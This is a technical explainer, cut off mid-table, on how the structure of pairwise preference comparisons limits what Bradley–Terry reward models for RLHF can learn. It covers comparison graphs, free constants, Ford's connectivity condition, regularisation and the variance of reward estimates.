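# How Sparse or Contradictory Preference Comparisons Limit What a Reward Model Can Learn

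## How do pairwise comparisons become a reward model and a graph?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. First, people (or other AI models) compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses with a high reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this last step as maximising the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, because a policy trained only to maximise an imperfect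 reward may exploit its errors. Direct preference optimization and similar methods merge the last two steps but also start from comparisons.

Developers infer the reward from a list of which response beat which, because they can't observe it directly. Real lists have gaps and contradictions. How much developers can learn from a list depends on which responses were compared and how often, and a graph is the natural way to represent this.

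### From votes to scores

The usual bridge from votes to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formulated again in 1952. It gives every response $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Solving for the difference in scores gives the logarithm of the odds:

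$$r_i - r_j = \log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)}.$$

If a response wins 75% of its votes against another, its odds of winning are 0.75/0.25 = 3. The gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of those odds, or 1.10. A 90% win rate gives odds of 9 and a gap of 2.20, an even split gives a gap of zero, and a unanimous vote gives an infinite gap.

The Bradley-Terry formula describes players who meet repeatedly, but people often compare two responses only once, so using it for responses needs a justification. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the 75% means that three in four annotators would pick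 the first response. Annotators do disagree in practice. OpenAI hired about 40 people to label data for InstructGPT, an early landmark of RLHF, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

With more than two responses, the scores have to fit all the votes at once. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, and $y_{ij}$ the number that $i$ won. If the votes are independent, the log-likelihood of a set of scores, in the form that Han, Luo and Xu (2026) use in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, is

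$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i<j}\Big[\,y_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j) + (w_{ij}-y_{ij})\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\Big].$$

Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximize this number. For a single pair with three votes against one, a gap of 0 gives −2.77, a gap of 2 gives −2.51, and a gap of 1.10 gives −2.25, which is the maximum. So the fit reproduces the observed win rate when nothing else affects the two scores.

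The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change its result. Statisticians fix the overall level by convention, often by making the scores sum to zero. OpenAI shifted the InstructGPT reward so that answers written by its labellers had an average score of zero.

### Four responses and eleven votes

Suppose that four responses, A to D, answer the same prompt, and that judges cast eleven votes on them.

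| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Win rate of the first | Log odds, first to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | 1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| B–C | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.69 |
| A–C | 1 | 2 | 33% | −0.69 |
| C–D | 1 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The comparison graph has a dot for each response and a line between any two that judges compared, weighted by the number of comparisons. Here, A, B and C form a triangle with weights 4, 3 and 3, and D is connected only to C, by a line of weight 1. The graph does not record which response won. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) applies the same idea to datasets too large to draw, using a probability distribution over prompts and unordered pairs of responses that records how often two responses are compared, regardless of which wins.

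The win graph drops the counts and has an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if $i$ beat $j$ at least once. All three pairs in the triangle split their votes, so arrows run both ways along each side. The only arrow between C and D runs from C to D. The missing arrow from D to C explains the infinite entry in the table and affects whether the best-fitting scores are finite.

Two matrices carry this picture into algebra. The incidence matrix has one row per edge and one column per response, with +1 for the first response of the pair and −1 for the second. With rows in the order of the table and columns A, B, C, D, it is

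$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $B$ by the column of scores gives $r_A-r_B$, $r_B-r_C$, $r_A-r_C$ and $r_C-r_D$, which are the only quantities that the likelihood depends on. Fitting a reward therefore means looking for scores whose differences $Br$ come close to the last column of the table. Which response gets the +1 is bookkeeping, since turning a pair round only flips the sign of its row and of its log odds. (Han and colleagues give each pair a column instead of a row, so their matrix is the transpose of this one.)

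The graph Laplacian adds the weights. If $W$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 4, 3, 3 and 1, then

$$L = B^{\top} W B = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & -4 & -3 & 0\\ -4 & 7 & -3 & 0\\ -3 & -3 & 7 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal counts the comparisons in which each response took part, and the other entries are minus the number of comparisons between two responses. Every row sums to zero, which is again the fact that a constant added to all scores has no effect. The use of $L$ becomes clearer from the expression

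$$r^{\top}Lr = 4(r_A-r_B)^2 + 3(r_B-r_C)^2 + 3(r_A-r_C)^2 + (r_C-r_D)^2.$$

When all scores are equal, the downward curvature of the log-likelihood is exactly $L/4$. Changing only A's score by one unit makes $r^{\top}Lr$ equal 7, while changing only D's makes it equal 1. The votes therefore constrain A's score seven times as strongly as D's, which depends on a single vote.

### A list of scores or a function

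So far the reward has been tabular, meaning a list of four numbers with nothing shared between them. A tabular reward is enough to rank four known items, but it can't be used to train a policy, because a policy keeps producing responses that nobody has judged. If it produces a fifth response E, the list has no entry for it.

A neural reward model computes the score from the text. In the usual construction, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a pretrained language model turns the prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$ (4,096 numbers for Mistral 7B), and a final layer with weights $\eta$ reduces the vector to one number, $r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. Developers commonly build this by replacing the language model's output layer with a layer that has a single output, then training the whole network on comparisons. If the features stay fixed and only $\eta$ changes,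 the task is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between winners and losers. The tabular reward is the special case in which each response's feature vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, so the feature differences are the rows of $B$.

When responses share features, comparing two of them also affects the scores of the others. Suppose a reward model uses one feature, the number of worked examples in an answer, and that A contains two examples and B contains one. A's 75% win rate over B, taken alone, gives the feature a weight of 1.10. If E contains three examples, the model scores it 1.10 above A and predicts that E would win 75% of votes against A, although no judge has seen E. This prediction is good if judges value each additional example equally, but the votes on A and B are not enough to determine whether they do.

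Sun and colleagues treat such features as necessary for reward modelling on sparse data. But the features do not remove every gap. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends the older results for fixed lists to RLHF in a weaker form, in which scores can be meaningfully compared only between responses, or features, that similar training comparisons connect. If judges compare answers only within domains, the data give no basis for comparing scores across domains.

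### The graphs that real collection produces

The simplest design collects one label for two responses to each prompt, so its graph consists of isolated edges. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, built a dataset of this kind at NVIDIA, with 40,476 samples. Each sample pairs responses from two different models, out of a pool of 17, and three to five annotators grade the pair on a six-step scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. The team kept the three grades that agreed most, threw out samples where even those lay far apart, and rounded the average to a single grade. They kept ties in the release but left them out of reward-model training. Combining the grades removes disagreement among annotators before training, so the win graph has one arrow per pair where the raw votes might have given arrows in both directions. Lambert, in *On “Preferences”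 and Preference Data*, observes that almost everyone also discards the strength of the preference by reducing such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley–Terry loss.

A comparison graph made up of isolated edges is about as sparse as it can be. It has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, whereas Sun and colleagues put the theoretical minimum for estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs on the order of $N\log N$.

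Rankings give a denser pattern of comparisons. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses implies a preference for each of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, so each prompt contributes a small complete graph. OpenAI's reward-model dataset had 33,000 training prompts, so it held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The pairs from one prompt are far from independent, since one person produced them all in one sitting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that shuffling all the pairs into one pool made the reward model overfit in a single pass, and that keeping the pairs from each prompt together in one training step stopped the overfitting. A complete graph contains many loops, but one person's ranking can't contradict itself around a loop, because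 it puts the responses in a single order.

A design between these two has each judge choose a favourite from a small set, typically of at most four responses, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. One choice among four responses yields three comparisons, all with the same winner, so the graph is a star and contains no information about how the losers compare. Two judges with different favourites cover five of the six pairs, and a third favourite completes the set. Most prompts never get that many judges. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released at Meta, is a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompt-and-response sets.

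All these designs compare only responses to the same prompt, so the graph of the whole dataset consists of many small disconnected components, and collecting more prompts adds more of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million after curation, and trained reward models on them using only the Bradley–Terry objective. This dataset presumably mixes several of the shapes above, but its size alone does not connect responses to different prompts.

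Leaderboards produce a very different graph, because the vertices are whole language models and every prompt adds votes to the same graph. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, an average of about 43,000 votes per model when each vote is counted for both models. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 90,951 possible pairs would have about 100. The spread is surely uneven, since the list includes systems from 2023 that have probably never been compared directly with the newest ones, but chains of shared opponents can still link them. A tabular reward suits this task well because there is one score per model to estimate and no unseen item to predict.

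### Missing links and contradictory loops

The four-response example contains both problems that comparison data can have. Without the single vote between C and D, the score $r_D$ drops out of the likelihood, so every value of $r_D$ fits the votes equally well. Only a comparison that involves D can then determine $r_D$, no matter how many more votes compare A, B and C. Likewise, in a larger dataset with a tabular reward, two disconnected groups of responses can be scored relative to each other only by adding comparisons that connect them.

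Every pair in the triangle has been compared, but no set of scores fits the results. Most judges prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, which would require $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. Ten votes could produce that pattern by chance. If the same win rates held over ten thousand votes, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, and the best Bradley–Terry fit would still get some of the win rates wrong. Such a conflict can appear only when comparisons form a loop. A dataset of isolated pairs has no loops, so some tabular reward can fit it arbitrarily closely, even if the same judges would have been inconsistent on a fuller set of pairs.

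## When do the comparisons determine one finite reward?

A Bradley–Terry fit with one free score per response can fail to determine a single finite set of scores, even when judges vote carefully. If a group of responses is never compared with the rest, many sets of scores fit the votes equally well. If a group is compared with the rest but never loses to them, the fit keeps improving as the group's scores rise, so no finite set of scores is best.

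### One free constant per component

The likelihood depends on the scores only through the differences $Br$ on compared pairs. A change $s$ to the scores therefore has no effect exactly when $Bs=0$, which means $s_i=s_j$ for every compared pair. Responses linked by a chain of comparisons must then have the same value of $s$, so $s$ is constant within each component but can differ freely between components. A graph with $c$ components thus leaves $c$ constants free.

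Without the vote between C and D, the four-response example has two free constants. The overall level of the scores is set by convention, but D's score relative to the triangle of A, B and C is unknown because no comparison determines it. A comparison between two components merges them and removes one constant, so connecting $c$ components takes at least $c-1$ comparisons.

Statistical software can hide the problem by imposing a convention. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend making the scores sum to zero rather than setting one reference item's score to zero, because the zero sum gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. One convention is enough for a connected graph, but a graph with several components needs one for each, and the fitted difference between two components then reflects only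 those conventions.

### Constants that cancel

RLHF data have at least one component for every prompt, so a tabular reward has at least one free constant per prompt. Whether these constants matter depends on what developers do with the reward.

They do not matter for the usual last step of RLHF if the penalty for drifting is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the policy that solves this problem as

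$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding a constant $C(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$. These factors cancel, so the policy stays the same. Solving the formula for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. It therefore cancels when the rewards of two responses are subtracted, and direct preference optimization (DPO) can train on comparisons without computing it.

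The constants do matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to block every response that scores below 2 or to pick the thousand best prompt–response pairs from a large pool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score has no probabilistic meaning, and that uses such as safety gating need an additional calibration layer. Training that layer requires something other than within-prompt comparisons, since these contain no information about the constants.

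*Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models on this kind of selection across prompts. It measures how the average reward from seventeen released scoring models differs between longer and shorter prompts, which within-prompt comparisons do not determine. Regression on absolute ratings could supply the missing reward levels, perhaps with some loss of accuracy in ordering pairs. In one comparison in *Poolwise*, a regression-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters ordered 69% of held-out pairs correctly, against 73% for its Bradley–Terry counterpart. At 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 72% and 75%.

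The same constants also cause problems for ensembles of reward models, even within a single prompt. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them −5 and −4. The models disagree about which response is better, but the minimum always equals the second model's score because that model's constant is lower. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls the minimum and the median meaningless in this situation. It adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls their midpoint towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which measures uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble, includes a similar centring term so that arbitrary offsets are not counted as uncertainty.

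Such penalties put the models in an ensemble on a common scale for each prompt, but they add no information about how answers to different prompts compare. The rewards for two excellent answers to one prompt and for two poor answers to another both end up centred near zero.

### A split within one prompt

Now take a new set of votes on four responses to a single prompt. A beats B and C beats D, each by log odds of 1, and nobody compares either of the first two with either of the last two. The scores

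$$r_A=t+1,\quad r_B=t,\quad r_C=1,\quad r_D=0$$

fit these votes equally well for every value of the offset $t$. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives the four responses equal probability, the optimal policy gives A and B a combined share of

$$\frac{e^{t+1}+e^{t}}{e^{t+1}+e^{t}+e+1}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

| Offset $t$ | A | B | C | D | Share of A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
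| −1 | 20% | 7% | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| 0 | 37% | 13% | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 20% | 20% | 7% | 73% |

In every row, A remains 2.7 times as likely as B, and C remains 2.7 times as likely as D, as the votes require. But the votes don't determine which row is right, and the policy's most likely response changes from C to A. A weaker KL penalty makes this worse, because $t/\beta$ then replaces $t$ in the formula. At $\beta=0.1$, the same two offsets give A and B a combined probability of either 0.005% or 99.995%.

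Using DPO to avoid training an explicit reward model does not help. The DPO loss on these votes depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's and the ratio of C's to D's, so moving probability from one pair to the other does not change the loss if both ratios stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards imply the same preferences if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. But preferences determine a tabular reward up to such a constant only if comparisons connect all the responses to the prompt.

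If $P$ prompts have $c$ components in total, $P$ of the $c$ free constants cancel in the policy and the other $c-P$ affect it. For example, a thousand prompts with two separate pairs each have 2,000 components, so 1,000 offsets affect the policy. One comparison per prompt linking its two pairs would determine all of these offsets, which another thousand votes on the original pairs could not do for any of them.

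This count includes only responses that someone has judged. Each unseen response is its own component, so in practice most links have to come from features that responses share, which a later section covers.

### Why consistent votes have no finite fit

Connecting the graph does not guarantee finite scores. With all eleven votes from the earlier example, D's only comparison is a loss to C. That vote contributes −0.31 to the log-likelihood if C scores 1 point higher than D, −0.0067 if the gap is 5, and −0.000045 if it is 10. Lowering D's score therefore always improves the fit.

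Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 showed that the Bradley–Terry model has a unique finite fit, up to adding the same constant to every reward, if and only if the win graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow its arrows from any response to any other. Equivalently, however one divides the responses into two groups, at least one response in each group has beaten a response in the other.

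To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a group $S$ never loses to the rest. Raising every score in $S$ by the same amount leaves the differences within $S$ and within the rest unchanged, but it raises the probability the model gives to each win by $S$ over the rest. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the scores in $S$ increase, and it has no maximum. If $S$ and the rest were never compared, the likelihood would stay flat, which is the problem of free constants again.

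The condition is also sufficient. Let $R$ be the gap between the highest and lowest scores among $n$ responses. In a strongly connected win graph, a chain of at most $n-1$ wins leads from the lowest-scoring response to the highest-scoring one. The scores climb by $R$ along the chain, so at some step a response beat an opponent whose score was at least $R/(n-1)$ higher. That vote contributes less than $-R/(n-1)$ to the log-likelihood. As $R$ grows, the log-likelihood falls without bound, so the best fit has a finite $R$. The best fit is unique because the log-likelihood on a connected graph curves downward in every direction except the one that adds the same constant to every score.

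Strong connection requires that whenever $i$ beat $j$, some chain of wins leads from $j$ back to $i$, so every response has to lie on a directed loop of wins. The shortest loop is a split vote, in which two responses have each beaten the other at least once. Votes that agree perfectly with a single ranking contain no loops, so they never have a finite fit.

The method needs some upsets, or votes for the lower-reward response, because the size of a preference in the Bradley–Terry model is estimated from how often they occur. A true win rate of 75% implies that a quarter of the votes go the other way, so upsets can occur even when a reward explains every win rate exactly. Without upsets, the votes give only the order of the responses.

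Knowing the order of outcomes by reward is not always enough to choose the best action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a case with a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky action that leads to a loss of 10 or a gain of $r_{\text{win}}$ with equal probability. Judges who never err prefer the gain to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss for any positive $r_{\text{win}}$. Their votes are therefore the same for a gain of 9 and a gain of 11, but the risky action has the higher expected reward only if the gain exceeds 10.

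Most of the collection designs in the previous section fail Ford's condition because a single label, one person's ranking and one person's favourite all give win graphs without directed loops. *ResponseRank* notes that, in principle, fitting such one-off labels without regularisation pushes utility differences towards infinity. When several judges compare an isolated pair, the condition holds for that pair if at least one judge disagrees with the others.

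The condition can fail in ordinary competitions too. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the example of the National Football League, in which each of the 32 teams plays only 13 others. In the 2008 season the Detroit Lions won no games, so the maximum-likelihood ratings did not exist. Even then, the rating gaps within each strongly connected group can still be finite, and Wu and colleagues suggest analysing the groups separately.

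### What regularisation fills in

Developers still get finite numbers from such data, because something other than the votes stops the scores from growing. A common choice is to subtract $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$ from the log-likelihood, which penalises large scores. Suppose one response beats another in all five of their comparisons. The penalty places the two scores symmetrically around zero, and the best gap $g$ satisfies

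$$\frac{5}{1+e^{g}}=\frac{\lambda g}{2}.$$

The left side is the push from the five votes to widen the gap, which weakens as the gap grows, and the right side is the push from the penalty to narrow it. The table below lists the solutions for several values of $\lambda$, both for this record and for a record of four wins and one loss.

| $\lambda$ | Gap after 5 wins out of 5 | Implied win rate | Gap after 4 wins out of 5 | Implied win rate |
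|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 84% | 0.9 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 97% | 1.3 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 5.2 | 99.5% | 1.4 | 80% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% | 1.4 | 80% |

With one loss, the penalty matters less as $\lambda$ shrinks, and the gap approaches the logarithm of 4. With no losses, every tenfold cut in $\lambda$ adds almost 2 to the gap. The five votes then establish which response is better, but the developer's choice of $\lambda$ determines the size of the gap. The gap would still depend on $\lambda$ with more votes if they all went the same way, since 50 wins out of 50 at $\lambda=1$ give the same gap as 5 out of 5 at $\lambda=0.1$.

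The same penalty also sets the offsets between components. Shifting a whole component doesn't change the likelihood, so its position depends only on the penalty, and the sum of squares is smallest when the component's average score is zero. In the example with two separate pairs, this gives $t=0$ and splits the policy evenly between them. That would be sensible if the pairs were of similar quality, but wrong if A and B came from a much stronger model than C and D, and we couldn't detect the error from the votes.

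Gradient descent without any penalty has a similar effect. Each vote raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, so a component's average stays at its starting value. For a tabular reward that starts at zero, this again gives $t=0$.

Another approach is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ of imaginary wins in each direction between items. In 2000, Conner and Grant proposed doing this for every pair, including pairs that were never compared. That always yields a unique finite fit, but the imaginary results for pairs that were never compared can change the ranking, as Yan shows with four items. Item 1 beat item 2 twice and lost to it once, item 4 beat item 3 twice and lost to it once, and item 1 beat item 4 in their only comparison. Item 2 ranks above item 4 with $\varepsilon=0.1$ but below it with $\varepsilon=0.5$.

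Yan therefore adds imaginary wins only to pairs that have met, and proves that a unique finite fit then exists exactly when the comparison graph is connected. This method adds no links between components, so the fit still fails when the comparisons leave the graph disconnected. In the four-item example, the ranking is the same for all six values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.001 and 2, but the gaps between rewards change. The fitted odds that item 1 beats item 3 are about 2,000 to 1 at the smallest value and 2 to 1 at the largest. This matters for RLHF because the policy depends on the gaps through $e^{r/\beta}$, not only on the ranking.

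A third option is to bound the scores. This also guarantees that a best fit exists, but Bong and Rinaldo (2022) object in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that in many settings nobody knows a suitable bound in advance.

### How often random comparisons meet Ford's condition

Researchers can check Ford's condition only after collecting the comparisons, but when planning a study, they want to know how likely it is to hold.

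If $m$ independent judges compare two responses and each prefers the first with probability $p$, the fit is finite unless the judges are unanimous. The probability of a finite fit is therefore $1-p^m-(1-p)^m$. When $p$ is 75%, four votes give a finite fit 68% of the time and ten votes 94% of the time. When $p$ is 90%, ten votes give a finite fit only 65% of the time, so pairs with a clear winner are the most likely to get an infinite reward gap.

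For larger graphs, Bong and Rinaldo prove a bound that applies to any pattern of comparisons. It uses a graph Laplacian that weights each edge by its number of comparisons times $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, where $p_{ij}$ is the true probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. The factor $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a 99% favourite, so lopsided comparisons add much less weight. If the spectral gap of this Laplacian is at least $2\log n$ for $n$ responses, Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt{n}$.

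The bound is general but loose. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and every pair gets one vote. The spectral gap is 25, well above the required 9.2, and the theorem caps the probability of failure at 20%. The true probability is far smaller. The most likely failure is that some response wins or loses all 99 of its comparisons, which has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-28}$.

For four responses the cap is 100%, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the small sets that RLHF labellers usually see. If four responses are equally good and each of the six pairs gets one independent vote, a direct count shows that 24 of the 64 possible outcomes (37.5%) are strongly connected.

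The theory is more informative about how the requirements grow. Let $M$ be the odds with which the best of $n$ responses would beat the worst. When judges compare every pair equally often, Bong and Rinaldo find that a finite fit is nearly certain for large $n$ if $M$ grows more slowly than $n/\log n$. If each pair is instead included at random with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least of order $\log n/n$, the guarantee requires $M$ to grow more slowly than $nq/\log n$. Halving the share of pairs compared therefore roughly halves how large $M$ can be.

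Han and colleagues let the probability of comparing two responses vary in any way between pairs, as long as it never falls below some minimum. If the range of true scores stays bounded and this minimum is large compared with $(\log n)^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of responses, the probability of a unique finite fit tends to one as $n$ grows. This threshold is only a factor of $\log n$ above $\log n/n$, the level at which random graphs become connected. For 1,000 responses, $\log n/n$ corresponds to about 3,450 of the 499,500 pairs, and $(\log n)^2/n$ to about 23,800. These figures give only a rough scale, because the theorem describes a limit and doesn't guarantee a finite fit at any particular $n$.

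All these results assume independent votes and a single pool in which chains of comparisons can reach every item. A leaderboard comes close to meeting both assumptions, but a dataset of unconnected prompts doesn't form a single pool, and the comparisons in one person's ranking aren't independent. The next section covers how large the errors are once the graph is connected.

### Rewards that add up over steps

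Some tasks hide a constant even when the comparison graph is connected and the fit is finite. In robotics and games, judges often compare segments, which are short stretches of behaviour, and the reward model assigns a reward to each step. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring a segment depends on its partial return, the sum of its rewards:

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in\sigma_1} r_t-\sum_{t\in\sigma_2} r_t\Big).$$

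(On the left, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the segments. On the right, the $\sigma$ outside the brackets is the logistic function.)

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step raises the total of a ten-step segment by $10c$. When two ten-step segments are compared, the constant cancels, so no number of such comparisons can determine $c$. Knox and colleagues show that this ambiguity can reverse the goal of a task. In their example, an agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so a five-step route earns −5 and a twenty-step route earns −20. Adding 2 to every step changes these totals to 5 and 20. The agent now does best by never reaching the goal, although every comparison between segments of equal length has the same probability as before.

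The constant is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, because it then adds the same amount to every total. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length. The constant is also harmless in standard RLHF for language models, which treats a whole response as one step and so adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt. It could matter if a model were rewarded turn by turn and could decide when to end the conversation.

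Comparisons can also reveal the constant if one segment ends early and the reward is zero after the task is over. If one segment reaches the goal after two steps and another continues for three, adding $c$ to the reward for each step before the task ends changes the difference between their totals by $c$. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) recommends making this convention explicit by having every finished episode continue forever in a final state with zero reward.

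Knox and colleagues favour a different model, in which people prefer the segment with less regret. Regret measures how far a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. If adding a constant to the reward changes which actions are best, it also changes regret and so affects which segment people prefer. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of all possible segments, this model recovers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. However, it relies on the stronger assumption that people can recognise good decisions.

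Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, encountered the hidden constant while testing whether people can learn to judge in a prescribed way. Their participants directed a delivery vehicle on a grid, with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and −1 for an ordinary move. In one experiment, the researchers trained ten people to judge by partial return and ten by regret, and gave ten others no such training. Each person then labelled 50 pairs of segments.

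Training people to use a partial-return rule changed how they voted. A noise-free version of the rule predicted 75.5% of their votes, against 53.7% of the untrained group's. Yet the rewards learned from the trained group's votes under the partial-return model often failed to produce near-optimal behaviour. The segments came from random actions, and the researchers suspected that too few pairs included a segment that ended early.

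To test this, they added 50 pairs to each dataset. In each new pair, one segment reached the destination in fewer than three steps and the other was still going after three. The labels came from the partial-return model with the true reward, not from people. Learning with the partial-return model then produced near-optimal behaviour more often for every group and training-set size, while results with the regret model were similar to before.

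The new pairs exposed the constant and also showed directly that reaching the destination is valuable. That second piece of information was also available to the regret model but made little difference there, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the missing pairs explain at least part of the failure.

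## How does the shape of a connected graph affect the error?

When the comparison graph is connected and the fit is finite, every reward difference has an estimate, but some estimates can be much less precise than others. Their precision depends on which pairs judges compared and how many votes they cast.

### Chains and parallel routes

Suppose $m$ judges compare two responses and the first truly wins with probability $p$. The observed win rate has variance $p(1-p)/m$. The estimated reward difference is the log odds of that rate, and the log odds change by about $1/(p(1-p))$ per unit of change in the rate. The variance of the estimated difference is therefore about

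$$\frac{1}{m\,p(1-p)},$$

which is $4/m$ for two equally good responses. A hundred votes give a variance of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.20.

Now suppose nobody compares A with C, but a hundred judges compare A with B and another hundred compare B with C. We can then estimate $r_A-r_C$ only by adding the estimates of $r_A-r_B$ and $r_B-r_C$. Their errors are independent, so the variances add up to 0.08, and the standard error is 0.28. Along a longer chain, the standard error grows with the square root of the number of links.

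A second route between A and C reduces the error. If a hundred judges also compare A with D and a hundred compare D with C, there are two independent estimates of $r_A-r_C$, each with variance 0.08, and their average has variance 0.04. When routes differ in precision, the lowest-variance average weights each estimate by the reciprocal of its variance, and the sum of these reciprocals is the reciprocal of the average's variance.

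Electrical resistors combine in the same way, following what Chen (2023) calls the series and parallel laws in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*. If an edge with $m$ votes is treated as a resistor of size $1/m$, the effective resistance $R_{ij}$ is the size of the single resistor that could replace the whole network between $i$ and $j$. Its reciprocal is the number of direct votes on $i$ and $j$ that would give the same precision. In the example with two routes, $R_{AC}$ is 0.01, so the 400 votes give the same precision as 100 direct votes on A and C.

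### The variance formula

In larger graphs, routes often share edges, so their errors are not independent and the calculation needs the graph Laplacian $L$. Let $y$ list the number of wins by the first response on each edge, and let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between these numbers and their expected values. At the best-fitting scores $\hat r$, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero:

$$B^{\top}\big(y-W\sigma(B\hat r)\big)=0.$$

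If the true rewards $r$ are nearly equal, every win probability is close to 1/2, where the logistic function has a slope of 1/4. Replacing the function by a straight line with that slope gives

$$\tfrac14 L(\hat r-r)\approx B^{\top}\varepsilon.$$

Each vote has a variance of 1/4, so the right-hand side has covariance $B^{\top}WB/4=L/4$. Solving for the errors gives them a covariance of $4L^{+}$, where the pseudoinverse $L^{+}$ acts as the inverse of $L$ for scores that sum to zero. With $e_i$ as the column that has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere,

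$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)\approx 4\,(e_i-e_j)^{\top}L^{+}(e_i-e_j)=4R_{ij}.$$

The last step uses the definition of effective resistance. When one unit of current enters the network at $i$ and leaves at $j$, the entries of $L^{+}(e_i-e_j)$ are the voltages at the nodes, and $R_{ij}$ is the voltage difference between $i$ and $j$.

If the rewards are not nearly equal, the variance of an estimated difference is the effective resistance in a graph whose edges have weight $w_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ instead of $w_{ij}$, with no factor of 4. Han and colleagues prove that, under conditions given below, the error in the estimate approaches a normal distribution with this variance. Chen points out that this resistance is also the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that an unbiased estimator can have, so a better method of fitting the rewards can't make up for a poorly shaped graph without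 introducing bias.

### Ten responses and 900 comparisons

Suppose judges compare ten nearly equal responses, casting 900 votes split evenly among the edges of one of four graphs. The table shows the least certain pair in each graph.

| Graph | Edges | Votes per edge | Effective resistance | Equivalent direct votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
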